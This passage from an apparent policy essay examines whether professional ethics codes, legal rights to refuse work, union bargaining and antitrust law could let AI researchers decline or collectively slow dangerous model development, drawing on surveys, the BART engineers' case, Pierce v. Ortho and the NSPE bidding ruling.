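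No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026, but other writers have relied heavily on the result. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* cites it, along with several other studies, to argue that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, a claim that one experiment of this size can't establish.

### Codes in other occupations

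The ACM experiment was modelled on Cleek and Leonard's *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998), a survey of 150 business students that found that company codes had no influence. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and only one besides Cleek and Leonard's that found no significant effect. This count ignores the quality of the studies, but it suggests that the ACM result is not typical.

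*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation, found in a meta-analysis that codes had a positive and significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour. So did the things that support a code, such as enforcement and the backing of senior managers. *Good apples in good barrels* also mentions meta-analytic evidence that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but warns that this evidence comes from a limited number of studies. The paper itself claims that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, which, if true, means that enforcement may have the least effect on the people who most need restraining.

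The ACM experiment tested a code without any of this support, which is also how most developers encounter the ACM code at work. The experiment may therefore be a fair test of the ACM code as it stands but provide little evidence about a code backed by a licensing board.

Management accountants are a closer comparison with AI researchers than business students are, because they work inside firms and have professional codes. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) surveyed 613 of them in the United States. Accountants whose employers had their own code perceived less wrongdoing at work. Professional codes made no difference to how much they perceived, and neither kind of code made them more likely to report it.

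This counts against the idea that a professional code can restrain a company from inside. One likely reason for the difference is that an employer sees its accountants' work and controls their pay and promotion, while a professional association does neither. But the survey cannot show that company codes reduced wrongdoing, because more honest firms may be more likely to adopt them, and the firms with codes also professed values beyond financial performance. *The effects of ethical codes on ethical perceptions of actions toward stakeholders* found that professionals at firms with codes were less accepting of questionable behaviour towards most of the groups a firm deals with, but the same doubt applies.

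The accountants' survey did not cover what happens to a company code when following it hurts the business, as it might for an AI lab that is falling behind its competitors.

### What developers do about their concerns

Interviews give a better picture of the pressure that the experiment left out. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, most of them experienced software engineers, about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses came up most often, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. People with concerns were more likely to volunteer, so the study can't show how common such concerns are, but it shows what tends to happen after someone raises one.

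Whether raising a concern could change anything depended largely on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer noticed a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several serious crane accidents, so the company investigated eagerly and found a data-entry error. The same engineer also described a system that rounded off the locations of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. The engineer proposed marking doubtful cases for a further check, but the client wasn't interested, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in objecting because the objection was to payday lending itself.

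A researcher who thinks an AI lab is moving too fast is more like the payday lender's employee than the engineer with the crane. Fixing a flaw in a model can help the lab sell it, but if the lab slows down, it gives up some of what it is competing for.

Some of the people in the study refused openly, with varied results. A developer of hospital software told a manager to "write me up or fire me" over a rushed update that might endanger patients, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Someone who turned down a contract learned that the company had hired another person, but a contractor who resigned heard afterwards that the client had cancelled the whole project. Others refused quietly, by doing the work badly or only pretending to do it. One respondent's employer had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use, which is a real but narrow right to refuse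 that the company could presumably withdraw.

Only one interviewee described using a code of ethics in an argument with management. This person worked on an application that matched people with jobs, and worried that nobody was vetting the employers properly. The interviewee quoted the organisation's own code while urging senior managers to spend more on the problem or slow the project down. The same interviewee recalled that after an ethical concern came up, a director said the aid sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was more or less over.

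Widder and colleagues found that money and immigration status often determined who could risk objecting. Having savings or no dependants made it easier. People on H-1B visas, which allow foreign specialists to work in the United States, may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't find another quickly. Several respondents described anxiety or depression after raising concerns. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, so the findings may not apply to AI labs, where many researchers have high salaries and other employers eager to hire them. Those researchers can more easily cope with losing a job, although they may also have valuable shares to lose.

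A larger survey of 217 software practitioners in many countries, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how often the problem arises. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among those who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. These figures are less bleak than the interviews, since most people who saw problems could intervene at least sometimes, and 61% felt their employer valued their opinions on ethics.

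Pressure from deadlines and investors seemed to reduce attention to ethical issues. Most respondents said their teams gave the most weight to quality when developing new features. Of the 22 whose teams put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with attention to ethical issues, as did 14 of the 25 whose teams put satisfying investors first. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but both pressures are strong in an AI race.

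Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior. More than half had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer.

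That 74% is close to the 80% chance assumed earlier that a colleague would take over a refused task. The real chance could be higher, because some of the 26% would only escalate the matter and might build the feature if their managers insisted. It could also be lower if one refusal encouraged others. The sample was not representative and the question was hypothetical. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that so many would comply may be explained by job pressure, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do the work. They think an industry-wide code like those in medicine and law could give developers some protection.

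In interviews for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several AI practitioners described growing tired of raising objections, which the study calls ethical fatigue. It often set in after colleagues had repeatedly dismissed concerns about fairness as impractical or unprofitable. One practitioner spoke of ending up as "the conscience in the room". A code that everyone on a team accepted might relieve that person of some of the burden, though none of these studies tested this.

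A code that AI developers wrote for themselves might also leave out things that other people care about. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) found that developers' values and political outlook differ significantly from those of the wider public. They note that researchers have paid little attention to whether developers could regulate their own field.

### Ethics teams under competitive pressure

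Large AI companies have tried to address ethical concerns through review processes and specialist teams, so that objecting does not depend on one brave employee. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared how this worked at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. "Ethics suppression" means that a company keeps its formal ethical oversight, but the oversight loses its influence over decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show, because the people who set up the oversight may have been sincere.

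Frimpong proposes five ways in which this happens:

- Ethics staff can advise but have no power to stop or change a project.
- Faster development leaves less time for review, which turns into a formality.
- Managers put speed and technical leadership ahead of ethical concerns.
- Responsibility is split among engineers, lawyers, policy staff and others, so nobody clearly has the final say.
- The company's public commitments are prominent, but the people responsible for them have little authority inside it.

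Frimpong's account of Google emphasises the split in responsibility and the dismissals of two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The account of OpenAI centres on the departures of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis, as commercial pressure grew after ChatGPT's success. Meta's oversight often reacted to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had well-developed rules before the recent AI boom, and Frimpong found less visible conflict there.

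The mechanisms are plausible, and the second links competition between companies to the daily work of their staff. If a rival's release date determines how long a review can last, reviewers may lose influence without anyone deciding to ignore them. Frimpong therefore recommends minimum testing periods and reviewers with the power to delay a release. Even if a professional code called for both, only the company or the law could put them in place.

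The evidence that competition causes the loss of influence is weak. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies over ethics, so the comparison includes no company facing little competition and none chosen because its oversight had held up. A single researcher interpreted the material, which consisted of public documents and press reports. These are likely to miss cases where an ethics team quietly changed a product. Microsoft is the hardest case for the theory. Frimpong treats it as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk, but the paper offers little evidence that Microsoft's oversight lost influence. A better test would need internal records of how often reviewers asked for a delay and got one, before and after a rival's major release.

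## The BART engineers and the legal right to refuse

People who object to their work often keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and how justified that fear is depends on the law. American engineers tried to change the law in the 1970s, after BART, a railway in California, fired three of them for warning about its train control system.

### What the engineers found

Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART, is a public railway serving San Francisco and neighbouring counties. Its trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control, and in 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract to build the control system. A consortium of engineering firms supervised the project. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* reconstructs what happened next from letters, memos and reports. Unger sided with the three engineers named in the title, but later inquiries supported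 their main criticisms.

Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, came to believe that neither the railway nor the consortium was equipped to oversee Westinghouse's work. He raised his concerns in five memos, beginning in April 1969. In one report he predicted that, once the system was fully operating, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, sent similar warnings, and managers told him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, objected to how contractors were installing and testing equipment, and to opening dates he thought were obviously unrealistic.

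Late in 1971 the three engineers went over their managers' heads and spoke in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Gordon Friedlander, who covered the railway for the IEEE's magazine, reported that Hjortsvang thought at the time that going public was the worst thing Helix could do. Helix gave a report to the whole board and then told the press. In February 1972 a consultant presented the criticisms to the board, the contractors answered them, and the board backed management by a large majority. Managers worked out who had talked to Helix, and in early March they told the three to resign or be fired. The engineers refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons.

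Passenger service began that September. Three weeks later a train ran past the end of the station at Fremont and injured several people. A short circuit had corrupted a speed command, so the train accelerated when it should have slowed down, according to Unger's encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. The engineers had not predicted this particular fault, but a legislative study and a panel of distinguished engineers confirmed that the project had serious weaknesses of the kind the BART engineers had described. BART later added a $1.3 million backup, which Westinghouse considered unnecessary, and sued its consultants and suppliers for $237.8 million, as IEEE Spectrum reported.

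Bruder had also asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help. Members of its local chapter investigated, and the society sent the state Senate a critical report on BART. But some of the society's officers, including the president who had taken up the case, accused the chapter of unethical behaviour because the society's code forbade criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. By the end of 1972 the society had withdrawn from the case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium. Anderson (1974), one of the investigators, concluded in *Ethical professionals without support* that the engineering societies of the time probably could not protect members who acted on their ethics. An association of AI researchers would face the same difficulty if most of its members worked for the labs.

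### The code as part of the contract

The engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief in which it argued about what an engineer's employment contract contains but took no position on the facts of the case.

A court can treat a contract as including implied terms, which neither side wrote down. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, the IEEE's lawyers asked the court to admit evidence of professional ethics and to recognise an implied term in every engineer's contract. This term would require engineers to protect public safety, and an employer who fired an engineer for doing so would breach the contract.

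An implied term would cover even an engineer who had never joined the IEEE, and an employer who broke it would owe damages. But a court would have to decide who counts as an engineer, which is harder for a machine learning researcher than for someone who designs signals. Employers might also write contracts that expressly exclude the duty.

No judge ruled on the idea, because BART offered a settlement soon after the IEEE filed its brief and the engineers accepted. The settlement was reportedly $75,000, less than a tenth of what they had asked for, but they were short of money and unsure of winning. They had also weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. They needed between one and two years to rebuild their careers.

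*Whistleblower Protection*, from the BART Office of the Inspector General, explains that California's Labor Code protects people from retaliation for reporting improper activity. The three engineers would be in a stronger position today, but they had reported a danger and had not refused any work.

The IEEE's support for engineers was uneven after the BART case. In 1978 it authorized a committee to recommend help for people whose employers had punished them for following the IEEE's code. The committee supported Virginia Edgerton, in a case about computers for New York's emergency-call system, and then did almost nothing similar for 18 years. Unger thought this was probably because hardly anyone knew the service existed.

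The IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996. One caller had found a misplaced valve in a respirator for infants, which could expose them to dangerously high pressure. Another worked on software for an intensive care unit, and their team was so far behind schedule that it planned to cut back on testing. The IEEE's executives closed the hotline after a year because they feared lawsuits. Yet the accountants' institute had taken more than 7,000 calls a year on a similar line without being sued, and insurers offered the IEEE $1 million of cover for about $5,000 a year. In 2005 the IEEE formally barred its committee from supporting members in disputes with employers. In ETHW's *Professionalism and Ethics Interview of Walter Elden*, Elden, who campaigned against the ban, says that the IEEE restored its advice and support in 2022.

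### What a court said a code can do

Five years after BART settled, the Supreme Court of New Jersey took up the question the settlement had left open, in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980). Employers normally need no reason to dismiss at-will staff, but by 1980 many American courts had made an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. An employer could be liable, for example, for firing someone because they served on a jury or refused to lie to a legislative committee. The court had to decide whether the exception also covered a doctor who thought her work was unethical.

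Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. Like many AI researchers, she had signed a secrecy agreement but no contract that guaranteed her job. In 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin at 44 times the concentration that regulators allowed in a soft drink, and scientists then disagreed about whether saccharin caused cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But everyone except Pierce decided to carry on after what appears to have been a directive from the marketing division.

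No trial on patients had begun. Ortho first had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Pierce objected even to applying. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Believing that Ortho was demoting her, she resigned. For the appeal, the judges assumed that the dispute over loperamide was the only reason she lost her job.

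The court adopted the public-policy exception, which lets employees sue if their employer fires them for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". It said that professionals have a special duty to follow their recognised codes as well as the law, and that this may oblige them to refuse an employer's instructions. A mandate of public policy can come from legislation, regulations, earlier court decisions and, "in certain instances", a professional code. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not be enough, and neither would personal morals.

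Pierce still lost, by six votes to one. The majority found the oath's promise never to do harm too general to forbid laboratory work on a drug that nobody could give to patients without FDA approval. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial without claiming it was dangerous, and had accepted that her supervisor was entitled to a different opinion. The majority saw this as a disagreement between doctors, in which the law did not require Ortho to take Pierce's side.

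Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a chance to use it at trial. He listed more specific codes on medical experiments, including the Declaration of Helsinki, whose 1975 version says doctors should not take part in research on people unless they are satisfied that the hazards are predictable. He doubted that FDA approval made a doctor's conscience unnecessary, because the FDA might never learn that a safer formula was within reach. He also asked whether Pierce was supposed to wait to object until the first infant was in front of her.

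Pashman's point about timing is persuasive. A professional who objects early gives the employer time to change course, so it is odd to give more protection to one who waits. But the more specific codes might not have saved Pierce's claim. They mostly concern experiments on people, and the majority stressed that Ortho was not yet planning to give the drug to anyone.

### Which codes have worked in court

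Later cases suggest that courts give a code more weight when the law backs it. In an early test of the New Jersey rule, a supermarket fired a pharmacist after a dispute over keeping the pharmacy open on a public holiday. He relied on a state regulation as well as his profession's code. A trial judge ruled that neither was a clear enough statement of public policy, but on appeal the New Jersey Superior Court allowed his claim to go ahead.

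Lawyers and accountants can also point to rules that bind them under their licences. Lexplug's *Steven Trzaska v. LOreal USA Inc* summarises a 2017 federal appeals decision about a patent lawyer at L'Oréal whose team had a quota of 40 patent applications for the year. His conduct rules forbade frivolous applications. The court held that dismissing an employee for refusing to break such rules could support a claim under New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act. In an accountant's case, the Colorado Supreme Court wrote that a professional who must choose between ethical obligations and a job is in "an intolerable position". *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice*, a law review article, quotes those words to argue for stronger protection in South Carolina.

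Without a rule of this kind, employees of drug companies have continued to lose in court. In *Debra Parks v. Alpharma, Inc., et al.* (2011), the Court of Appeals of Maryland rejected an employee's claim because she could not identify a clear mandate of public policy that her employer had violated.

This gives AI researchers another reason to care whether a code comes from a professional association or a licensing board. When an employer tells a lawyer to break a conduct rule, a judge can see that the state forbids what the employer is asking for.

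### Conscience clauses for health workers

Legislatures have given some health workers a right to refuse work without having to prove it is illegal. In the United States, the Church Amendments of the 1970s bar hospitals that receive certain federal funds from punishing staff who refuse, for religious or moral reasons, to take part in abortions or sterilisations. A less familiar clause bars institutions with a federal health department grant or contract for biomedical or behavioural research from punishing health-care staff who refuse, for the same reasons, to assist in any lawful health service or research activity.

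That clause protects a refusal to do lawful research, which is close to what a worried AI researcher would want. But it covers only health-care personnel, and only where their employer receives federal money. Enforcement is also weak. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse could not sue her hospital under the Church Amendments, so she could only complain to the government department that pays the grants.

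Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets people decline to participate in an abortion unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court read "participate" narrowly, holding that two senior midwives could refuse hands-on care but had no right to refuse to supervise or support the staff who provided it. A similarly narrow reading of a right to refuse AI work might protect the person who launches a training run, but not the engineers who prepare the data or keep the computers working.

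These clauses are manageable partly because they name particular procedures, such as abortion, so a hospital can plan its rota around staff who object. There is no similar agreement about what counts as "dangerous AI research".

### Germany's search for other work

In Germany, by contrast, employers with more than ten staff generally need a good reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for six months. The constitution also protects freedom of conscience, and labour courts take it into account when they decide which tasks an employer may assign.

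The Federal Labour Court applied this approach to drug research in a 1989 decision, which Kort (1990) discusses in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*. A doctor at a drug company had refused to work on an anti-nausea drug because company papers suggested that it might also be useful for radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The court ruled that an employer may not assign work that creates an avoidable conflict of conscience. Judges ask whether the objection is sincere, without deciding whether it is correct. They also consider whether the employee should have expected such work when taking the job, how badly the employer needs this person to do it, and whether other work is available. If there is none, the employer may be able to dismiss the employee.

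A 2011 case shows the same limits. A Muslim shop assistant refused to work in a department store's drinks section because he believed his religion forbade any involvement in distributing alcohol. *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal*, a summary by the law firm GÖRG, explains that refusing a contractual task can justify dismissal. The Federal Labour Court nevertheless overturned a ruling for the store and sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined whether the store could have given him other work.

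A claim can still fail because of the burden it would place on the employer. In 2026 a tram driver in Munich failed to win a judgment on conscience in a dispute linked to opposition to militarisation. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which supported the driver, quoted the transport company's concern about "disproportionate additional effort".

Pierce would have had a better argument under the German approach because Ortho had other projects for her, although she never chose one. An AI researcher at a large lab with plenty of other work could benefit in the same way. Someone who had joined a small team specifically to train the most capable models would have a weaker argument, since the employer could say the conflict was foreseeable.

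### A researcher in California refuses

Suppose a lab in San Francisco plans to train a new model. A researcher there thinks that the model could help people build biological weapons and that the lab's precautions are inadequate. The researcher's manager disagrees. No statute or regulation forbids the training run, and the researcher's contract says employment is at will. The researcher declines to work on the training run, and the lab fires them.

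California's courts do recognise a public-policy exception. In the case that established it, an oil company had dismissed an employee who refused to join an illegal scheme to fix retail prices. But the policy must have a basis in the constitution, a statute or a regulation, and the researcher has none to cite. The state's Labor Code separately protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity, but only if it would break a law or regulation. A sincere belief that the work is dangerous is not enough. Workplace safety law can protect someone who refuses hazardous work that violates a safety standard, but only if the hazard is to the employee or their colleagues.

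The ACM code would probably not help either, because it relies on members' own ethical judgment, and the New Jersey judges distinguished a profession's recognised rules from an employee's personal morals. A rule such as "do not train a model above this level of capability until it has passed these tests" would give a judge a much clearer standard to apply. Even then, a Californian court would also expect the policy behind the rule to be found in law.

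The lab could also argue, as in *Pierce*, that training a model harms nobody until the lab releases it. But Ortho needed a regulator's permission to give its drug to patients, whereas this lab can use its model internally without such permission, and a model connected to other computers might do damage before any release. That makes the researcher's concern more reasonable than Pierce's in one respect, but the law the researcher needs is still missing.

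So the lab could very probably dismiss the researcher lawfully. Small changes to the example could alter the result.

| Change to the facts | Researcher's likely position |
|---|---|
| The training run would violate a statute or regulation | Protected for refusing |
| The run would breach the safety framework that California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and follow | Possibly protected, because breaking the framework can also break the law |
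| The researcher reports the danger to the authorities | Whistleblower law may apply, but it protects the report and not the refusal |
| The contract lets staff decline certain projects | Could sue if the lab broke that promise |
| The lab is in Germany | The lab would normally have to consider other work first |

An in-house lawyer at the same lab would have more protection. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that such lawyers can sue in some circumstances if an employer fires them for following a mandatory rule of their profession. A researcher who objected to the same project for the same reason would have no professional rules that the state will enforce.

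A contractual right to refuse work is the most direct solution for a researcher whom no statute protects, and Google's staff have tried to bargain for one. Someone with rare skills might also get one when joining a lab, but few people are likely to ask, because they would have to raise the possibility of refusing work before they had started.

### Would every employee get a veto?

The majority in *Pierce* feared that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued. The worry applies to AI as well, because researchers disagree widely about which systems are dangerous, and almost any project at a lab with several hundred researchers would probably draw an objection from at least one of them. An employee who blocks lawful work also isn't accountable to the public, as legislators and regulators are when they restrict it. A broad right to refuse would also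 protect refusals that safety advocates dislike. For example, an engineer who considers a model's restrictions a form of censorship could decline to build them.

Pashman replied that Pierce had never asked for a veto. She wanted to stay out of the project without losing her position, and Ortho was able to continue it by reassigning staff. The difference between declining to take part in a project and blocking it resolves most of the objection. A hospital can still provide abortions when one nurse declines to assist, and a German employer can move an objector to other work.

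The difference between refusing to work on a project and having the power to stop it matters less when the objector is hard to replace. If only four people can run a crucial part of the training and three of them refuse, the project may stop even though none of them claims a power to stop it. That possibility appeals to people worried about the race between labs, but it is a problem for employers, because a lab delayed by a few months could lose its lead to a rival in another country. A legislature could limit the damage by requiring notice, so that nobody walks out in the middle of a training run, and by letting the lab hire a replacement while the objector does other work.

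In the ordinary case, though, the right to refuse would slow a lab down very little. In the earlier example, there was an assumed 80% chance that a colleague would take over a refused task, and protecting the objector's salary doesn't by itself lower that chance. It would fall only if some colleagues shared the objection and had been complying because they were afraid of losing their jobs.

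## The engineers' ban on competitive bidding and competition law

Refusing dangerous work has more effect when people at rival firms refuse too. But rivals who agree to hold back may break competition law (antitrust law in the US). Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". In 1978 the US Supreme Court applied it to an engineering society's code of ethics and struck down a ban on competitive bidding that the society had defended as a protection for the public.

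### The rule and the argument for it

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted its ban on competitive bidding in July 1964. Until a client had chosen an engineer, members could not give the client any figure, whether in dollars, days of work or a percentage of the construction cost, that would let the client compare engineers on price. The client was supposed to pick an engineer on background and reputation and only then negotiate a fee. If the client insisted on bids, the engineer had to argue for a different procedure and, if that failed, withdraw.

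The ban required engineers to refuse requests for bids. It protected them much as Davis thought a code should, because their colleagues had to refuse too.

The US government sued in 1972, arguing that the society's members had agreed to suppress price competition and had deprived customers of its benefits. The society admitted the essential facts but defended the ban on safety grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) quotes this defence in full. The society argued that designing an economical structure takes expensive testing and calculation, so an engineer who has won a job with a very low bid is tempted to skimp on the design and specify a wasteful structure. The client would then save on the fee but might pay more for the building. The society also argued that if clients hired the lowest bidder regardless of skill, some of what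 they built would be dangerous.

This argument's claim about cost was plausible, since engineering fees came to about 5% of construction costs but the engineer's work directly determined 50% to 80% of those costs.

### Why the Court would not weigh safety against competition

The trial judge had made no finding on whether bidding led to worse engineering. The society wanted a court to look at the evidence, but the Supreme Court held that the answer would not change the outcome.

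Almost every contract restrains trade, so courts read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without studying the industry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by looking at the particular business and the purpose of the restraint. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the majority opinion, traced this rule to an English case of 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise reduced competition a little, but it made the bakery easier to sell. Under either approach, Stevens wrote, judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public.

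The society's defence failed that test. Its rule could improve safety only by keeping fees higher than bidding would, so by defending the rule on those grounds the society admitted that it suppressed competition. Stevens called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He added that if danger to the public justified an exception, the makers of cars, drugs and aircraft parts could all claim one, and little of the Act would remain. An industry that thinks it needs special treatment has to ask Congress, which had already exempted farm cooperatives and insurers from parts of the law.

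The ruling still allowed an engineer acting alone to refuse to quote a price, and a customer to decide that quality mattered more than cost. Congress had even told federal agencies to select engineers by a method similar to the society's. The society's mistake was to impose that choice on every customer, including experienced ones with simple projects.

All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal, though Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, had doubts about the majority's reasoning. He thought the ban was far too broad because it applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information. But he did not want to rule out every professional rule that reduces competition. Minimum standards of competence, for example, may mean fewer doctors and still be worth having. An AI code would have a better chance under Blackmun's approach than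 under the majority's, which allowed ethical rules to "regulate and promote" competition but not to replace it.

The remedy also barred the society from publishing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, although the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that this restriction on opinions violated the society's freedom of speech. The society deleted its ban on competitive bidding from its code, according to NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025). According to the same article, the Supreme Court relied on the case again in 2021, when it rejected limits on education-related payments to college athletes and repeated that exceptions to the Sherman Act are a matter for Congress.

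Stevens assumed that customers who are free to choose will generally get safer products. That is reasonable when the customer bears the risk, but the people who drive over a bridge did not hire its engineer. Stevens acknowledged that defective products could harm "the public at large" and still refused to let manufacturers protect the public by limiting competition. His position is easier to accept for bridges, which must meet building codes whatever the engineer charges, than for an AI model that no comparable standard covers.

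### Licensing boards run by practitioners

A state that creates a licensing board can give a profession more power than any association has. The Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own policies, and boards have claimed the same immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court limited boards' immunity in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. By 2003, non-dentists had started offering teeth whitening at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, and many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It did this without making a formal rule, which an independent state commission could have reviewed. It also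 suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. The non-dentists stopped offering the service.

The board said it was protecting the public. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, rejected that defense because ample evidence suggested that the procedure was safe.

The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if it carries out a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be active in the market. An unused power to step in is not enough. The majority was concerned that practitioners can confuse their own interests with the public's without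 noticing, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

The same could happen to a state board of researchers from the leading AI labs. Its members would be unusually well qualified to recognise a dangerous training run, but they would benefit from finding a smaller competitor's model unsafe. The 2015 ruling permits such a board, but the state would need officials who understood AI well enough to overrule the board's decisions, and the labs would be trying to hire the same people.

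### Agreements to slow down

The Prisoner's Dilemma that describes a safety race also describes a price war. Two shops would each earn more if both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so prices fall. An agreement to keep prices high would solve the shops' problem at their customers' expense, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. In a safety race, by contrast, outsiders are worse off when the firms fail to cooperate. Since the 1978 ruling, labs cannot count on a judge to consider that difference.

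The legal risk depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead (2026) explains this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to deal with the danger.

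Labs that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk because they have made no agreement. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to limit output. Under an intermediate arrangement, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

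For a pause to last, labs also need commitments, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed, and the penalty clause might be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

The table applies this reasoning to terms that a code or pledge might contain. The assessments are estimates, because judges have rarely considered such terms in AI.

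| Term | Likely view of a US court |
|---|---|
| One lab or researcher decides alone to hold back | Lawful, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Labs share methods for testing whether models are dangerous | A safety standard, if each lab still sets its own prices and pace |
| No lab releases a model until it passes a published test that any developer can take | Could be either, depending on how closely the test tracks a real danger |
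| A common auditor can tell all labs to pause | Uncertain, even with separate contracts |
| All labs stop training for six months | A restriction on output, possibly illegal per se |
| Each lab releases at most one major model a year | A restriction on output, possibly illegal per se |
| Labs charge a minimum price to cover safety costs | Price-fixing |

The legally safest terms probably do the least to slow a race. A common limit on research sharply cut the risk in Gan's model, but it is the kind of term a lab's lawyers would be most likely to reject.

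Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

### Why unions can do what firms cannot

A strike is also an agreement among competitors to withhold what they sell, and in the early twentieth century courts applied the Sherman Act to unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and in 1932 with the Norris–LaGuardia Act, which sharply restricted court orders against strikes. The law lets employees act together mainly because one employee can rarely negotiate with a large company on equal terms. Courts also protect many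 of the agreements that unions reach with employers, because collective bargaining would be pointless if the resulting contract were illegal.

Independent professionals do not get this protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in private practice in Washington who had agreed to stop representing poor defendants until the city paid them more. Crowell & Moring's *The Legacy Justice Stevens Left on Antitrust* (2019) quotes the finding that their aim was "to obtain higher prices for their services". The engineers in the 1978 case were in a similar position, since the ban on bidding mattered mainly to the about 12,000 members who sold their services to clients as consultants.

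Most AI researchers are employees, so those at an American lab could probably bargain together for a right to refuse certain projects, and a union could make the same demand at every lab in turn. But the union could not safely agree with one lab to force those terms on the others. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it conspires with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors.

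A union would also find some demands easier to pursue than others. An employee's assigned tasks are close to an ordinary working condition, but a lab could argue that a model's release date is a business decision it has no duty to bargain over. Federal labour law also excludes supervisors, and many senior researchers supervise other people. The union at Google DeepMind's London office comes under British law, which has its own rules on strikes.

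A union contract is therefore legally safer for employed researchers than an agreement between their employers. It also binds the lab, which a professional code does not.

### Proposals for an exemption

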